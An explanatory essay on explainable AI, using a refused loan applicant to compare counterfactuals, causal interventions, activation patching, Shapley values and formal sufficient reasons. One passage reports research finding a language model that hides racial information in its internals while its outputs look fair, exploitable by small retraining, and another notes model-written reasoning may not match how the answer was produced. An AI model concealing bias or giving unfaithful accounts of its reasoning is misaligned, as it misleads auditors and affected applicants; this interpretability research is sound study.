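This program gives the same output as the original rule for every possible applicant. Many XAI methods work by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, so they can't be used to determine which of the two programs is running, or whether Ana's debt was a cause of her refusal. The difference may not matter much to Ana, because if she earned more, the debt check would run and the program would still refuse her. It would matter a great deal to an engineer who wants to know why the debt check never appears in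 the logs.

### Changing the file and changing the life

So far the interventions have changed only Ana's file, where her debt stays high whatever we do to her income. But if her actual income rose, her debt might fall. Suppose Ana's debt is high because her pay doesn't cover her rent. We can represent this in the causal model with an equation that makes high debt depend on low income. If we then intervene to raise her actual income, her debt falls too, though in practice this could take years. Neither condition in the bracket is then true, so the model approves her despite the missed payment.

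So Ana's low income fails the but-for test in a causal model of the file and passes it in a causal model of her life. Both results are correct, because they come from different interventions. The first intervention is the right one for finding out how the bank's model behaves. The second is more relevant to advising Ana, though it requires knowledge of her circumstances that the bank's model doesn't contain. Tešić and Hahn report that the vast majority of algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations don't account for causal structure in the world.

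The gap can be wider still when an input is an effect of what the model predicts. A model that predicts salaries might use whether someone rents a penthouse. Changing that input would change the prediction, but renting a penthouse doesn't raise anyone's salary. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, consider the common practice of measuring an input's effect by how much the prediction changes when the input moves from its current value to a baseline. They call this effect inherently an association, and study when it would show that the input is a direct cause of the outcome in the world. Unobserved features limit what can be concluded. The word "association" makes sense only for the outcome in the world. If changing an entry in Ana's file changes the model's output, the entry is a cause of that output, even if it has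 no effect on whether she would repay.

### Do counterfactual explanations mislead people about the world?

Tešić and Hahn tested whether counterfactual explanations lead people to confuse the two. They asked 93 native English speakers living in the UK or Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly affect salary (education, and working in the public or private sector), some have little to do with it (owning an office plant), and some are more likely to result from a high salary (renting a penthouse).

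Tešić and Hahn divided the participants at random into three groups:

- a control group of 30, who heard nothing about AI;
- a prediction group of 31, who learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000;
- an explanation group of 32, who also saw a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

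For each factor, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with that factor to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend that Tom adopt it to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation as their measure of causal belief.

The explanation group gave significantly higher recommendations than the prediction and control groups (p < 0.001 for both), which did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.74). The explanation group's expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from the prediction group's (p = 0.36). This suggests that the explanations changed what people thought would raise a salary, not just what they thought is correlated with a higher one. For education and sector, the recommendations did not differ significantly between groups, probably because people already believed that these affect salary.

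The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn describe the first experiment as underpowered. They ran a second with 271 participants, in which half of those in each condition also read a note. Every version of the note said that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. The control group's version did not mention AI, but the other two also said that AI systems learn correlations, and the one in the explanation condition added that the explanations were about correlations too. Participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions.

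Without the note, the explanation group again gave the highest recommendations. Among people who saw explanations, those who also saw the note gave lower recommendations than those who did not (p = 0.01). Their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

However, the note did not return people's recommendations to what they would have been without the AI system. In the full comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's preprint, recommendations from the group given explanations and the note still differed from those in both control groups. Merely learning that an AI system used the factors seems to have affected people's recommendations in this larger experiment, with or without the note.

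There is fairly good evidence that explanations of this type can change people's advice, since the main effect appeared twice. The evidence about what people believe is weaker. A participant who read that an office plant would flip the prediction might have given the plant a few more points out of politeness, and one who read a warning about correlation twice could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see. The explanations were also unusually simple, with one invented factor at a time, and most people already have opinions about salary. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for less familiar subjects, but did not test this.

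Users can misread a counterfactual even as a description of the model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that seven participants in a study assumed that the features in the smallest change that would flip a prediction were the ones that mattered most to the original prediction. But if an applicant fails one condition narrowly and another by a wide margin, the smallest change might involve only the first.

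### Intervening inside a network

An internal component can carry information without being a cause of the network's output. Researchers can often read the information out, for instance by training a small program to predict an applicant's income from the component's activity, but the network may never use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating readable information as evidence that changing it would change the output. In Freiesleben and König's example, a bird classifier has a neuron that responds to wings, but removing the neuron may barely affect how the network classifies birds with different wings.

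The remedy is to intervene on the component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a common method called activation patching. A language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The researcher runs the model on "The managers" and saves the activation of one component. Then they run it on "The manager" and record how much higher it scores "is" than "are". Finally, they run "The manager" again with the saved activation in place of the component's own, and measure how much the difference in scores changes. A large change is evidence that the component is a cause of the choice of verb.

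*It's How You Ask (2026)* uses the method to study gender-associated language. Its experiments replace a layer's activations for a prompt with those from the same prompt written in the other gendered style. The replacements changed the output most in layers 0 to 7. In a separate test, the style was easiest to read from the activations at layer 5, so in this case the information about style and its effect on the output were in roughly the same place.

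Because patching usually tests components one at a time, it has the same weakness as the but-for test. Mueller argues that if two components each suffice for an effect, removing either one changes little, and a researcher may conclude that neither is a cause. Preemption is also a problem. Researchers have found "backup" components in language models that take over when others are removed, and a search that removes one component at a time will miss the backups.

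Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off. Under the loan rule, the model approves an applicant with a missed payment, a good income and little debt, but refuses her if her income is changed to low. Switching low income on reveals an effect that removing Ana's low income didn't reveal. This shows that income can be a cause, but not that it was one in Ana's case.

Mueller admits that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination by simultaneous causes in a large language model. Often several components add to an effect, and researchers can then measure each one's contribution. The problem may therefore be less common in practice than it seems in theory. But Mueller also warns that some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and researchers would systematically miss those.

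In the recent result most relevant to Ana, from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair matched in income, credit score and other relevant details, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, answer either "approve" or "deny" for each application. The model's approval rates and confidence did not differ by race, but its internal activations did, and the difference grew through the layers until just before the end.

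To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann averaged it over all the pairs and added multiples of the average to the activations for individual applications. At sensitive layers, this reversed almost all the decisions. Pushing applications towards one group changed many decisions, while pushing them towards the other changed few. Qwen2.5, another open model, showed the opposite asymmetry. Intervening at Gemma's later layers had little effect, but the difference taken from those layers had a strong effect when the researchers added it at layer 24, in the middle of the model. They conclude that the model had learned to suppress the information rather than discard it.

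This is good evidence that racial information inside the model can cause denials, and Tripathy and Buckmann show that someone could exploit it, for instance by retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. But it doesn't show that race was an actual cause of any ordinary decision. Approval rates were the same for both groups when nobody intervened, and the interventions used between 5 and 40 times the average difference, which may be far more than any name produces by itself. If this model had refused Ana, an auditor could learn from the experiment that her name could have mattered under tampering, but not whether it contributed to her refusal.

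### Causes and reasons

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, on whose work Miller's survey draws heavily, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes and intentional action by the reasons for it. If a loan officer ticks the wrong box because the form is confusing, the confusing form is a cause. If the officer refuses Ana on purpose, we expect a reason, meaning the beliefs and desires he acted on, such as thinking she would default and wanting to protect the bank. In Malle's account, people also explain intentional actions by the history behind the reasons, such as the officer's training at a cautious branch. The training helped produce his reasons, but he did not weigh it when he made the decision.

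The distinction between causes and reasons is easy to apply to the bank's one-line rule. The rule has no beliefs or desires. Ana's missed payment is a cause of the refusal, and any reasons belong to the staff, who wrote the rule because they believed that applicants who have missed a payment default more often. Telling Ana that "the model was worried about your debts" would be false, or at best a figure of speech.

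Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether more capable systems can have reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does, and by that standard some AI systems could have reasons. Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued in 2017 that people will tend to treat autonomous systems as intentional agents whether or not they are, so the systems should explain themselves in the terms people use for each other. Their argument is about what users expect, so it could succeed even if the systems have no reasons.

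Freiesleben and König think there is no good reason to assume that deep networks learn the concepts humans use, partly because training doesn't require the networks to communicate with people about the world. If they are right, a network might contain nothing that corresponds to the belief that Ana will default. But they were writing in 2023 about networks in general, with image classifiers as their main examples. Their point about communication is much less persuasive for language models, which people train on human writing and use for conversation.

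Freiesleben and König also separate a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, from an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. People often offer only justifications for what they do, sometimes without knowing it, but Freiesleben and König argue that XAI should meet a higher standard. In a related argument about people, the philosopher Donald Davidson wrote in 1963 that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not do it for that reason. Davidson thought that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action.

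If that is correct, we can test a stated reason without first deciding whether the system has a mind. Suppose a language model refuses Ana and writes that her income is too unstable. We could edit her file to show a steady income and run the model again. If it now approves her, the instability made a difference. If it still refuses her, the stated reason may have been only a justification, or it may have been a real cause, like her low income under the bank's rule, with a second cause that would have led to the refusal anyway.

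## The reasoning that links causes to the phenomenon

The bank's letter linked Ana's missed payment and low income to her refusal by saying "it refuses everyone who has both". General statements like this are the oldest proposal in modern philosophy of science for what links causes to a phenomenon, and objections to them led philosophers to propose several others. XAI methods also supply their own links, though some supply none.

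### Deduction from laws

For Hempel and Oppenheim, a successful explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law without which the conclusion wouldn't follow. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). Valentino and Freitas repeat one of Hempel's examples: mercury is a metal, all metals expand when heated, and somebody put a cool sample of mercury in hot water, so the sample expanded.

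Hempel thought such an argument gives us understanding because it shows that the phenomenon was to be expected. He concluded that explanations and predictions have the same structure and differ only in when we ask for them. Anyone who knew Ana's record and the bank's rule in advance could have predicted that the bank would refuse her.

Not every true generalisation is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Hempel's example of a school board whose members in 1964 all happened to be bald. Being on the board doesn't explain why any of them was bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to separate laws from accidental generalisations, and no later proposal has won general acceptance. The bank's rule is not a law of nature, but it is more than an accidental generalisation because it also determines what would happen to people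 who have not applied yet.

Two counterexamples did the most damage to this model of explanation. In the first, we deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's position and the laws of light, and this explains the length. We can deduce the pole's height just as soundly from the shadow's length, the sun's position and the same laws, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Ana's case has the same problem. The AI model refuses only people who have missed a payment, and it refused Ana, so she must have missed one. The refusal proves that she missed a payment but doesn't explain why she did.

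The second counterexample comes from Wesley Salmon. John Jones takes birth control pills regularly, and no man who does so gets pregnant, so John doesn't get pregnant. The argument meets all of Hempel's conditions, but the pills aren't why John doesn't get pregnant. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Similarly, the bank could truthfully tell Ana that it refuses everyone who has a missed payment, a low income and a library card, even though the library card has no effect on its decision.

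The philosopher Michael Scriven doubted that explanations need laws at all. If you say that your knee hit the desk and knocked over the inkwell, he argued, you have explained the spill without citing any law. Hempel replied that anyone who says this tacitly asserts that some law connects the two events. This might also be how "because" can stand in for the link in everyday replies. But knowing only that some regularity connects her missed payment to the refusal wouldn't help Ana much. She needs to know which regularity it is to work out what would happen if she earned more.

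### Probabilities, processes and interventions

Many generalisations hold only some of the time. Hempel allowed for this by accepting explanations that make the phenomenon highly probable. In 1971 Salmon dropped the requirement of high probability and asked only whether a fact makes a difference to the probability. Within a group A, a fact C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

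Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without birth control pills, so the pills are irrelevant. To explain an outcome fully in Salmon's sense, we divide the group into subgroups until no further fact changes the probability, and then say which subgroup the individual belongs to.

We need these subgroups to deal with correlated facts. In the earlier example of a model that looks only at income, learning Ana's postcode raised the expected chance of refusal from 0.5 to 0.8, so by the formula alone her postcode is relevant. But once we divide the applicants by income, learning her postcode no longer changes that chance.

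Salmon accepted this view's odd consequence that the same facts can explain opposite outcomes. If patients like John have a 20% chance of a quick recovery, that figure and the facts behind it explain why he recovered quickly or why he didn't, whichever happened. A more serious problem is that probabilities don't determine causes. The pattern of probabilities can be the same whether one thing causes two others or the three form a causal chain.

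Salmon later tried to explain events by tracing the physical processes that lead up to them. He counted a moving billiard ball as a causal process because a scratch made on the ball stays on it as it moves. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock objected that the ball also carries chalk from the cue, and tracing the ball's path doesn't show that the next collision depends on its momentum and not on the chalk. A complete record of a neural network's arithmetic has the same defect, because it includes the inputs that made no difference to the output along with those that did.

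Such a record can also be too detailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when a gas expands into a larger container, tracing every molecule would not show that many other sets of paths would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, a record of the calculation for Ana would not show that many different applicants would have got the same result.

James Woodward's account, which Overton summarises, bases the link on causal dependence. An explanation should show how the phenomenon would have been different if we had intervened on its causes. This handles both counterexamples. Making the flagpole taller lengthens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by moving a lamp closer doesn't change the pole's height. John still won't get pregnant if he stops taking the pills. Overton objects that causal accounts leave out mathematical explanations, because numbers don't cause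 anything.

### Fitting a case into a wider pattern

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher proposed that an explanation works by unifying different phenomena. In Kitcher's version, the link is an argument pattern, a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For example, "organisms with two copies of the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" fits the pattern "organisms with two copies of A develop P". Scientists look for the set that yields the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns, and a derivation is an explanation if it uses a pattern from that set. The last clause of the bank's letter is a small example, since we could reuse it for any other applicant with both problems.

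Kitcher used this idea to answer the flagpole objection. We already explain the sizes of things by how they were made and what has happened to them since. A second pattern of explanation that derived sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it couldn't replace the first because many objects don't cast a usable shadow.

This answer doesn't work in every case. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' future positions from their present positions and velocities, and their present positions from their future positions and velocities. Both patterns unify the same facts equally well, but we normally think only the first explains anything. Overton also objects that on Kitcher's view a shallow explanation stops being an explanation when a deeper one becomes available. If so, the bank's rule would no longer explain Ana's refusal once somebody had explained the rule, which seems wrong.

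Valentino and Freitas combine unification with causation. They surveyed the philosophical accounts and analysed collections of written explanations that researchers use to build and test AI systems that answer scientific questions. They conclude that an explanation must cite causes or mechanisms, but that it mainly serves to show how an event fits a broader pattern. This may be truer of science than of other subjects. A science student wants to learn the broader pattern, while Ana might be satisfied with an explanation that applies only to her.

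### Overton's 25 forms

Overton thinks that philosophers disagree about the link partly because they have studied different kinds of explanation. The core relation, which supports the link between explanans and explanandum, depends on what sort of thing each of them is. Overton proposes five categories, and Tuckey and colleagues applied them to a neural network that classifies pictures of animals:

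| Category | What it contains | In the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements and observations | The input image, the recorded activations and the predicted class |
| Entities | Particular things | This network, with its neurons and parameters as they are at the time of the prediction |
| Kinds | Types of thing | The network's architecture, or the neuron as a type of component |
| Models | Descriptions of how kinds behave | The equation for a neuron's activation |
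| Theories | Principles for building models | Gradient descent, a general method of training |

The explanans and the explanandum can each come from any of the five categories, which gives 25 forms of explanation. Overton calls four of them primary, each with its own core relation: a theory justifies a model, a model describes a kind, an entity is an instance of a kind, and data are measurements of an entity. In five others, both parts come from the same category, as when one entity causes another. The remaining 16 are combinations of these.

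Tuckey and colleagues show how two forms of explanation can account for the same phenomenon. Students add sulphuric acid to water, and the reading on a pH meter falls from 7 to 5. One explanation is that the solution now contains more hydrogen ions, which are entities. Another is the equation pH = −log[H⁺], which is a model. Similarly, we can explain a neuron's activation in the neural network by citing the neurons in the layer before it, or by giving the equation used to compute it. Such explanations are meant to let the user find out how the system works, though Tuckey and colleagues concede that the explanations don't directly help the user trust the result.

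In Ana's case, a statement of the bank's rule would be a model that explains a particular decision. If she asked why the bank has that rule, the answer might be a theory of lending, linked to the rule by justification instead of causation.

Overton developed the account from 25 sentences containing a form of the word "explain", then tested it on 100 random sentences and 25 random abstracts from *Science*. All 25 of its forms of explanation appeared at least once. The account fitted at least a quarter of the random sentences, or about half counting inferences from evidence to an explanation. This is broader evidence than philosophers usually offer. But Overton devised the categories and also sorted the sentences into them, often after filling in parts that the text left implicit, so another reader might have sorted them differently.

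### Sufficient reasons and smallest changes

*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a gradual movement from deduction to statistics in both philosophy and XAI. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, applied explicit rules that a person could follow. Most machine-learning models have no such rules, and popular methods for explaining them estimate weights or fit a simpler model. But some researchers have returned to deduction, in what they call formal XAI.

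Their main tool is the sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are and contains nothing superfluous. It is also called an "abductive explanation" or "prime implicant explanation" (*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, 2026). *Explaining Explanation* (Amgoud and Lorini, 2022) gives the example of a rejected loan. The explanans is a salary below 40K together with being in debt, the explanandum is the rejection, and the paper labels the link between them "abductive".

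Ana has two sufficient reasons:

- {missed payment, low income}
- {missed payment, high debt}

The bank's letter gave the first of these sufficient reasons. All three of her problems together also guarantee a refusal, but they aren't a sufficient reason, because we could leave out either her income or her debt and the refusal would still be guaranteed.

A sufficient reason is much like an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, but it avoids both counterexamples. It can't include a library card, because it contains nothing superfluous. It also can't explain an input by the output, because its premises have to be inputs and its conclusion the output.

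We can also ask which of Ana's problems would have to go for her to be approved. The smallest changes are the contrastive explanations we met earlier:

- {missed payment}
- {low income, high debt}

Here a set is "smallest" if we can't leave anything out of it, so the second set counts even though it is larger than the first. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines these sets by which inputs would have to change, without specifying their new values. If the model used Ana's exact income, the set would include her income but not how much she needed to earn.

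Each sufficient reason shares at least one member with each smallest change. If they had nothing in common, we could make the change without altering anything in the sufficient reason. That is impossible, because the change would get Ana approved, while the sufficient reason guarantees that the model refuses her.

Conversely, if we fix any set of Ana's values that shares a member with every smallest change, we can't make any of those changes in full, so no change to the other inputs will get her approved. The sets that guarantee a refusal are therefore exactly those that share a member with every smallest change, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets of this kind.

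The same argument works with sufficient reasons and smallest changes swapped. If we let at least one input from every sufficient reason vary, the inputs that stay fixed no longer guarantee refusal, so some new values for the varied inputs will get Ana approved. The smallest changes are the minimal sets of inputs that include at least one from every sufficient reason.

In Ana's case, a set that meets {missed payment} must contain the missed payment. To also meet {low income, high debt}, it must contain her low income or her high debt. This gives exactly her two sufficient reasons, {missed payment, low income} and {missed payment, high debt}.

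*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, attributes this duality to recent work that built on research by Raymond Reiter. Because of the duality, an input appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some smallest change. The duality can also speed up computation. According to *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, computing a sufficient reason takes more solver calls than computing a smallest change. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the changes first and deriving the sufficient reason with the fewest members from them is often faster than computing that reason directly.

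The guarantee needs to cover all possible inputs, not just those in a sample. Amgoud and Lorini give a table of seven cases showing whether somebody goes hiking. In the table, the person never hikes when not on vacation and always hikes when there is no meeting, so "not on vacation" looks like a sufficient reason for staying home and "no meeting" looks like one for hiking. But these reasons conflict when the person has neither a vacation nor a meeting, a case missing from the table, so at least one of them must be wrong. A program that looks for guarantees only in the bank's past decisions could make the same mistake about Ana.

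### Two rules with the same weights

Shapley values instead give each of Ana's three problems a share of the credit for her refusal. To calculate them, we start with an applicant who has none of these problems, whom the model approves, and add the problems one at a time. In each of the six possible orders, exactly one addition turns the approval into a refusal. A problem's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which adding it does this.

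Now suppose that another bank refuses people under a different rule:

refuse = missed payment OR (low income AND high debt)

This bank would also refuse Ana. The table shows which problem gets the credit under each rule.

| Order of addition | First bank: missed payment AND (low income OR high debt) | Second bank: missed payment OR (low income AND high debt) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, income, debt | Income | Missed payment |
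| Missed payment, debt, income | Debt | Missed payment |
| Income, missed payment, debt | Missed payment | Missed payment |
| Income, debt, missed payment | Missed payment | Debt |
| Debt, missed payment, income | Missed payment | Missed payment |
| Debt, income, missed payment | Missed payment | Income |

Under both rules, the missed payment gets the credit in four of the six orders, and income and debt get it in one each. Ana's Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 at both banks.

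But if Ana clears her missed payment, the first bank will approve her and the second will still refuse her, because her income is low and her debt is high. She would also have to raise her income or reduce her debt before the second bank approved her. The weights don't show how the causes lead to each decision, so a user who saw them would probably guess that clearing the missed payment is enough, which is true at only one of the banks.

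The weights match because Ana's sufficient reasons at each bank are her smallest changes at the other. For example, {missed payment} and {low income, high debt} are her sufficient reasons at the second bank and her smallest changes at the first. As a result, the problem that gets the credit in any order in the table at one bank also gets it in the reverse order at the other. Shapley values average over all the orders, so the two totals have to agree. In this comparison, we therefore can't use the weights to distinguish what was enough to get Ana refused from what has to change to get her approved.

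Comparing Ana with the whole population of applicants instead would distinguish the two rules. Suppose half of the applicants have each problem, independently of the others. The missed payment then gets a weight of 11/24 at the first bank and 5/24 at the second, while income and debt get 1/12 each at both. But the missed payment still has the largest weight at both banks, and without knowing the rule, Ana would have no obvious way to tell whether 5/24 means that clearing the missed payment is enough.

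LIME, another popular method, does provide a kind of link. Mattioli and colleagues describe it as approximating the model near one case with a linear classifier. The classifier's formula shows how the inputs combine to give its output, but the model itself may combine them differently. A language model can also write out reasoning for its answer, though this may not be the reasoning that produced it.

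### What weights are good for

Some advocates of formal methods reject Shapley values altogether. They call an input relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a case in which the input with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs, some models have an irrelevant input with a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Both papers warn that such values will make people look at the wrong causes.

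The bank's rule shows a mild version of the problem. Consider again the applicant with no missed payment, a good income and high debt. Her only sufficient reason for approval is her clean record, so her income is irrelevant. But if we compare her with the same population as before, her good income lowers the expected chance of refusal by 1/24. (Her clean record lowers it by 5/12, and her high debt raises it by 1/12.)

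A defender of Shapley values could reply that 1/24 correctly reflects a different fact, which is that someone is less likely to be refused if all we know about them is that they have a good income. The value is misleading only if we take it to mean that her approval depended on her income. The proofs also show that bad cases exist but not how often they occur in practice, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* suggests further research on which functions have these problems.

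The other advantage of attribution methods is that they need relatively little computation. To estimate Shapley values, a program only has to run the model on altered inputs, and it can sample feature orders at random instead of trying them all. It doesn't need to prove anything about inputs it hasn't tried, and it can often treat the model as a black box.

Weights are also enough for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether a model with 500 inputs relies on postcodes can use a ranking to choose which inputs to test directly. Different attribution methods may rank the same inputs differently, but the auditor needs only a rough ranking. Ana can't use a rough ranking in this way, because she has one decision to deal with and may spend a year paying off the wrong debt if she relies on it.

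### The cost of a guarantee

The usual way to find a sufficient reason is to start with all the inputs fixed and try to release them one at a time. For each input, a program called a verifier checks whether the output could change if that input and those already released took other values. We leave the input released if the output can't change and fix it again otherwise.

Suppose we go through Ana's file in alphabetical order. We can release her debt, because her missed payment and income still guarantee a refusal. We then can't release her income or her missed payment, so we end up with {missed payment, low income}, the same causes the bank gave in its letter. If we had started with her income, we would have got {missed payment, high debt}. So the order of the inputs, which has nothing to do with Ana's interests, can determine which causes she hears about.

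For the bank's rule, a verifier has only eight combinations to check. A neural network that classifies images may have hundreds of pixels as inputs, each with many possible values, and the checking time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore usually accept a weaker guarantee that covers only limited changes to the other pixels.

Verified explanations can take hours to compute. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested a network with about 17 million parameters on small colour photographs. A standard explanation took just over seven hours per image on average, even though each pixel could vary by only about 6% of its range. For handwritten digits, it took about four hours and kept 452 of the 784 pixels, which tells a user very little. The verifier had timed out on those pixels, so many of them may have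 been unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues' method separates pixels that the verifier shows can change the output from those for which its result is inconclusive. This reduced the average time for the photographs to under two hours. These averages come from only three images in each set, so they are a rough guide to how long the method takes.

Another way to save time is to release many inputs at once, but checking each one separately isn't enough. For example, we could release Ana's income or her debt, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates a limit on the combined effect of a group of inputs. The limit is deliberately cautious, so the guarantee is sound, but the explanation may include inputs it doesn't need.

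On one network that recognises traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds to find an explanation with 322 inputs. VeriX+, the leading earlier method, took 185 seconds to find one with 338. On another of the four networks tested, the full version of FAME gave larger explanations than VeriX+ (333 inputs against 313), although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the gains in size and speed as consistent. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports times under 70 seconds for several more complex networks, but again on handwritten digits and with a more limited guarantee.

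*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) says that existing verifiers still don't scale to state-of-the-art neural networks, and that finding the sufficient reason with the fewest members belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is even harder than the class verifiers normally solve. The language model in the mortgage experiment described earlier has about 12 billion parameters, roughly 700 times as many as the largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested.

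For text, there may also be no sufficient reason. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that for inputs such as strings and graphs, whether one exists depends on both the model and what the explainer is allowed to pick out. Suppose a model approves any application letter that doesn't contain the word "bankrupt". No passage in the letter guarantees approval, because a longer letter could contain the same passage and also the word "bankrupt". The model approves the letter because the word is missing, and an explainer that can only highlight passages can't show that.

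But many lending decisions don't need a model of this size. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among the models for which efficient exact methods exist. If the bank uses a decision tree, computing time is a poor reason for sending Ana a list of weights.

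## How people pick a few causes out of many

Even if the bank could compute every cause of Ana's refusal, it could never fit them all into a letter. She may have missed the payment because she lost her job, and lost her job because a factory closed. The bank's lending policy and training data also have causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted the causes in a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. Miller, who describes the chart, reports that people rarely if ever expect a complete account. They pick one or two causes and treat those as the explanation.

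### Finding causes and choosing among them

The cognitive process in Miller's account has two steps. People first find out what caused the event, then choose which of those causes to mention, a step called causal selection. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that people take the results of the first step for granted during the second. When lightning starts a forest fire, people know that the fire also needed oxygen, but they still say that the lightning caused it.

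Hilton has two terms for leaving a cause out. In the first step, we discount a possible cause when other information makes us doubt that it was a cause at all. Ana might suspect that the model refused her because of her age, and suspect this less once she hears about the missed payment. In the second step, we background a cause when we still believe it contributed but it doesn't help answer the question. If Ana asks why the bank approved her neighbour, who also has a missed payment, but refused her, we background her own missed payment.

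A mistake in the first step puts a false statement in the bank's letter. A mistake in the second step can mislead Ana even if every statement in the letter is true. She may conclude, for instance, that she only needs to earn more.

In practice the steps overlap, because nobody can imagine away every event that led to an outcome. People try only a few, and unusual events are among the easiest to imagine away. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this with the story that Hilton later charted, in which a teenager on drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined they were his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They were more likely to undo the route or the departure time when it was the unusual detail in their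 version. When participants imagined they were the teenager's family instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done.

### The criteria in Miller's survey

The table lists the main criteria in Miller's survey and the kind of support Miller describes for each.

| Criterion | What people tend to prefer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A cause that was present in the actual case and absent in the foil | Philosophical argument and experiments |
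| Abnormality | An unusual cause | Experiments |
| Intention | A deliberate act | Experiments |
| Recency | A later event over an earlier one | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Necessity, sufficiency and robustness | A cause that the outcome required, that needed no help, or that would have worked in other conditions too | Mainly argument |
| Responsibility | A cause that comes close to being necessary | An experiment with a team game |
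| Coherence | A cause that fits what the user already believes | A psychological theory and tests of it |
| Simplicity | Fewer causes | Experiments |
| Generality | A cause that accounts for more of the events in question | Experiments |
| Relevance | A cause that is useful to the user, even if another is more probable | Experiments |

Miller discusses the last four as criteria for judging an explanation, not for choosing which one to give. An explainer who wants to satisfy the user has reason to consider both kinds of criteria.

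The evidence on intention comes from experiments by Hilton and colleagues. In one example, a car crashes on an icy road, and the water that froze came from a storm, an accidental spill, or someone who sprayed the road on purpose. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. When an earlier and a later cause were of the same type, such as two natural events, participants had little preference for the later one, which is one reason to doubt that recency matters much by itself.

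The philosopher Peter Lipton holds that people prefer necessary causes. Suppose that either of two mutations gives a beetle longer wings, but only at certain temperatures. On this view, people should cite the temperature, even if they know which mutation the beetle has. The bank's rule in Ana's case has the same structure, with the missed payment in place of the temperature and low income and high debt in place of the mutations.

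### Faulty seals and oxygen

In 1986 Hilton and Slugoski proposed the abnormal conditions model, which builds on observations by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. According to this model, an explainer cites a necessary condition that departs from what they and the user both regard as normal. Miller illustrates the model with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Because of faulty seals" seems a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every launch, but most shuttles don't have faulty seals.

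Selecting causes by contrast also excludes the oxygen, because it was present at the launches that went well. The two criteria can lead to different choices, for example when Ana's missed payment is very unusual among the bank's applicants but the neighbour she compares herself with has one too.

The example also shows that people can cite a less certain cause and leave out a more certain one. Miller notes that the faulty seals were only a likely cause, while the oxygen was a known one. Explainers leave out the oxygen because they assume everybody already knows about it.

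What counts as abnormal depends on the setting. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, imagine a place where people regularly strike matches, but a fire starts only on the very rare occasions when oxygen is present. There, people should be more inclined to call the oxygen a cause. Similarly, "you missed a payment" is a natural answer from a bank where hardly any applicants have missed one, but would be strange from a lender that specialises in people with bad payment records.

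### When the ordinary cause gets the credit

People prefer the more unusual of two causes when the outcome needs both. Icard and colleagues predicted that this preference would reverse when either one alone would be enough, and tested this in two online experiments.

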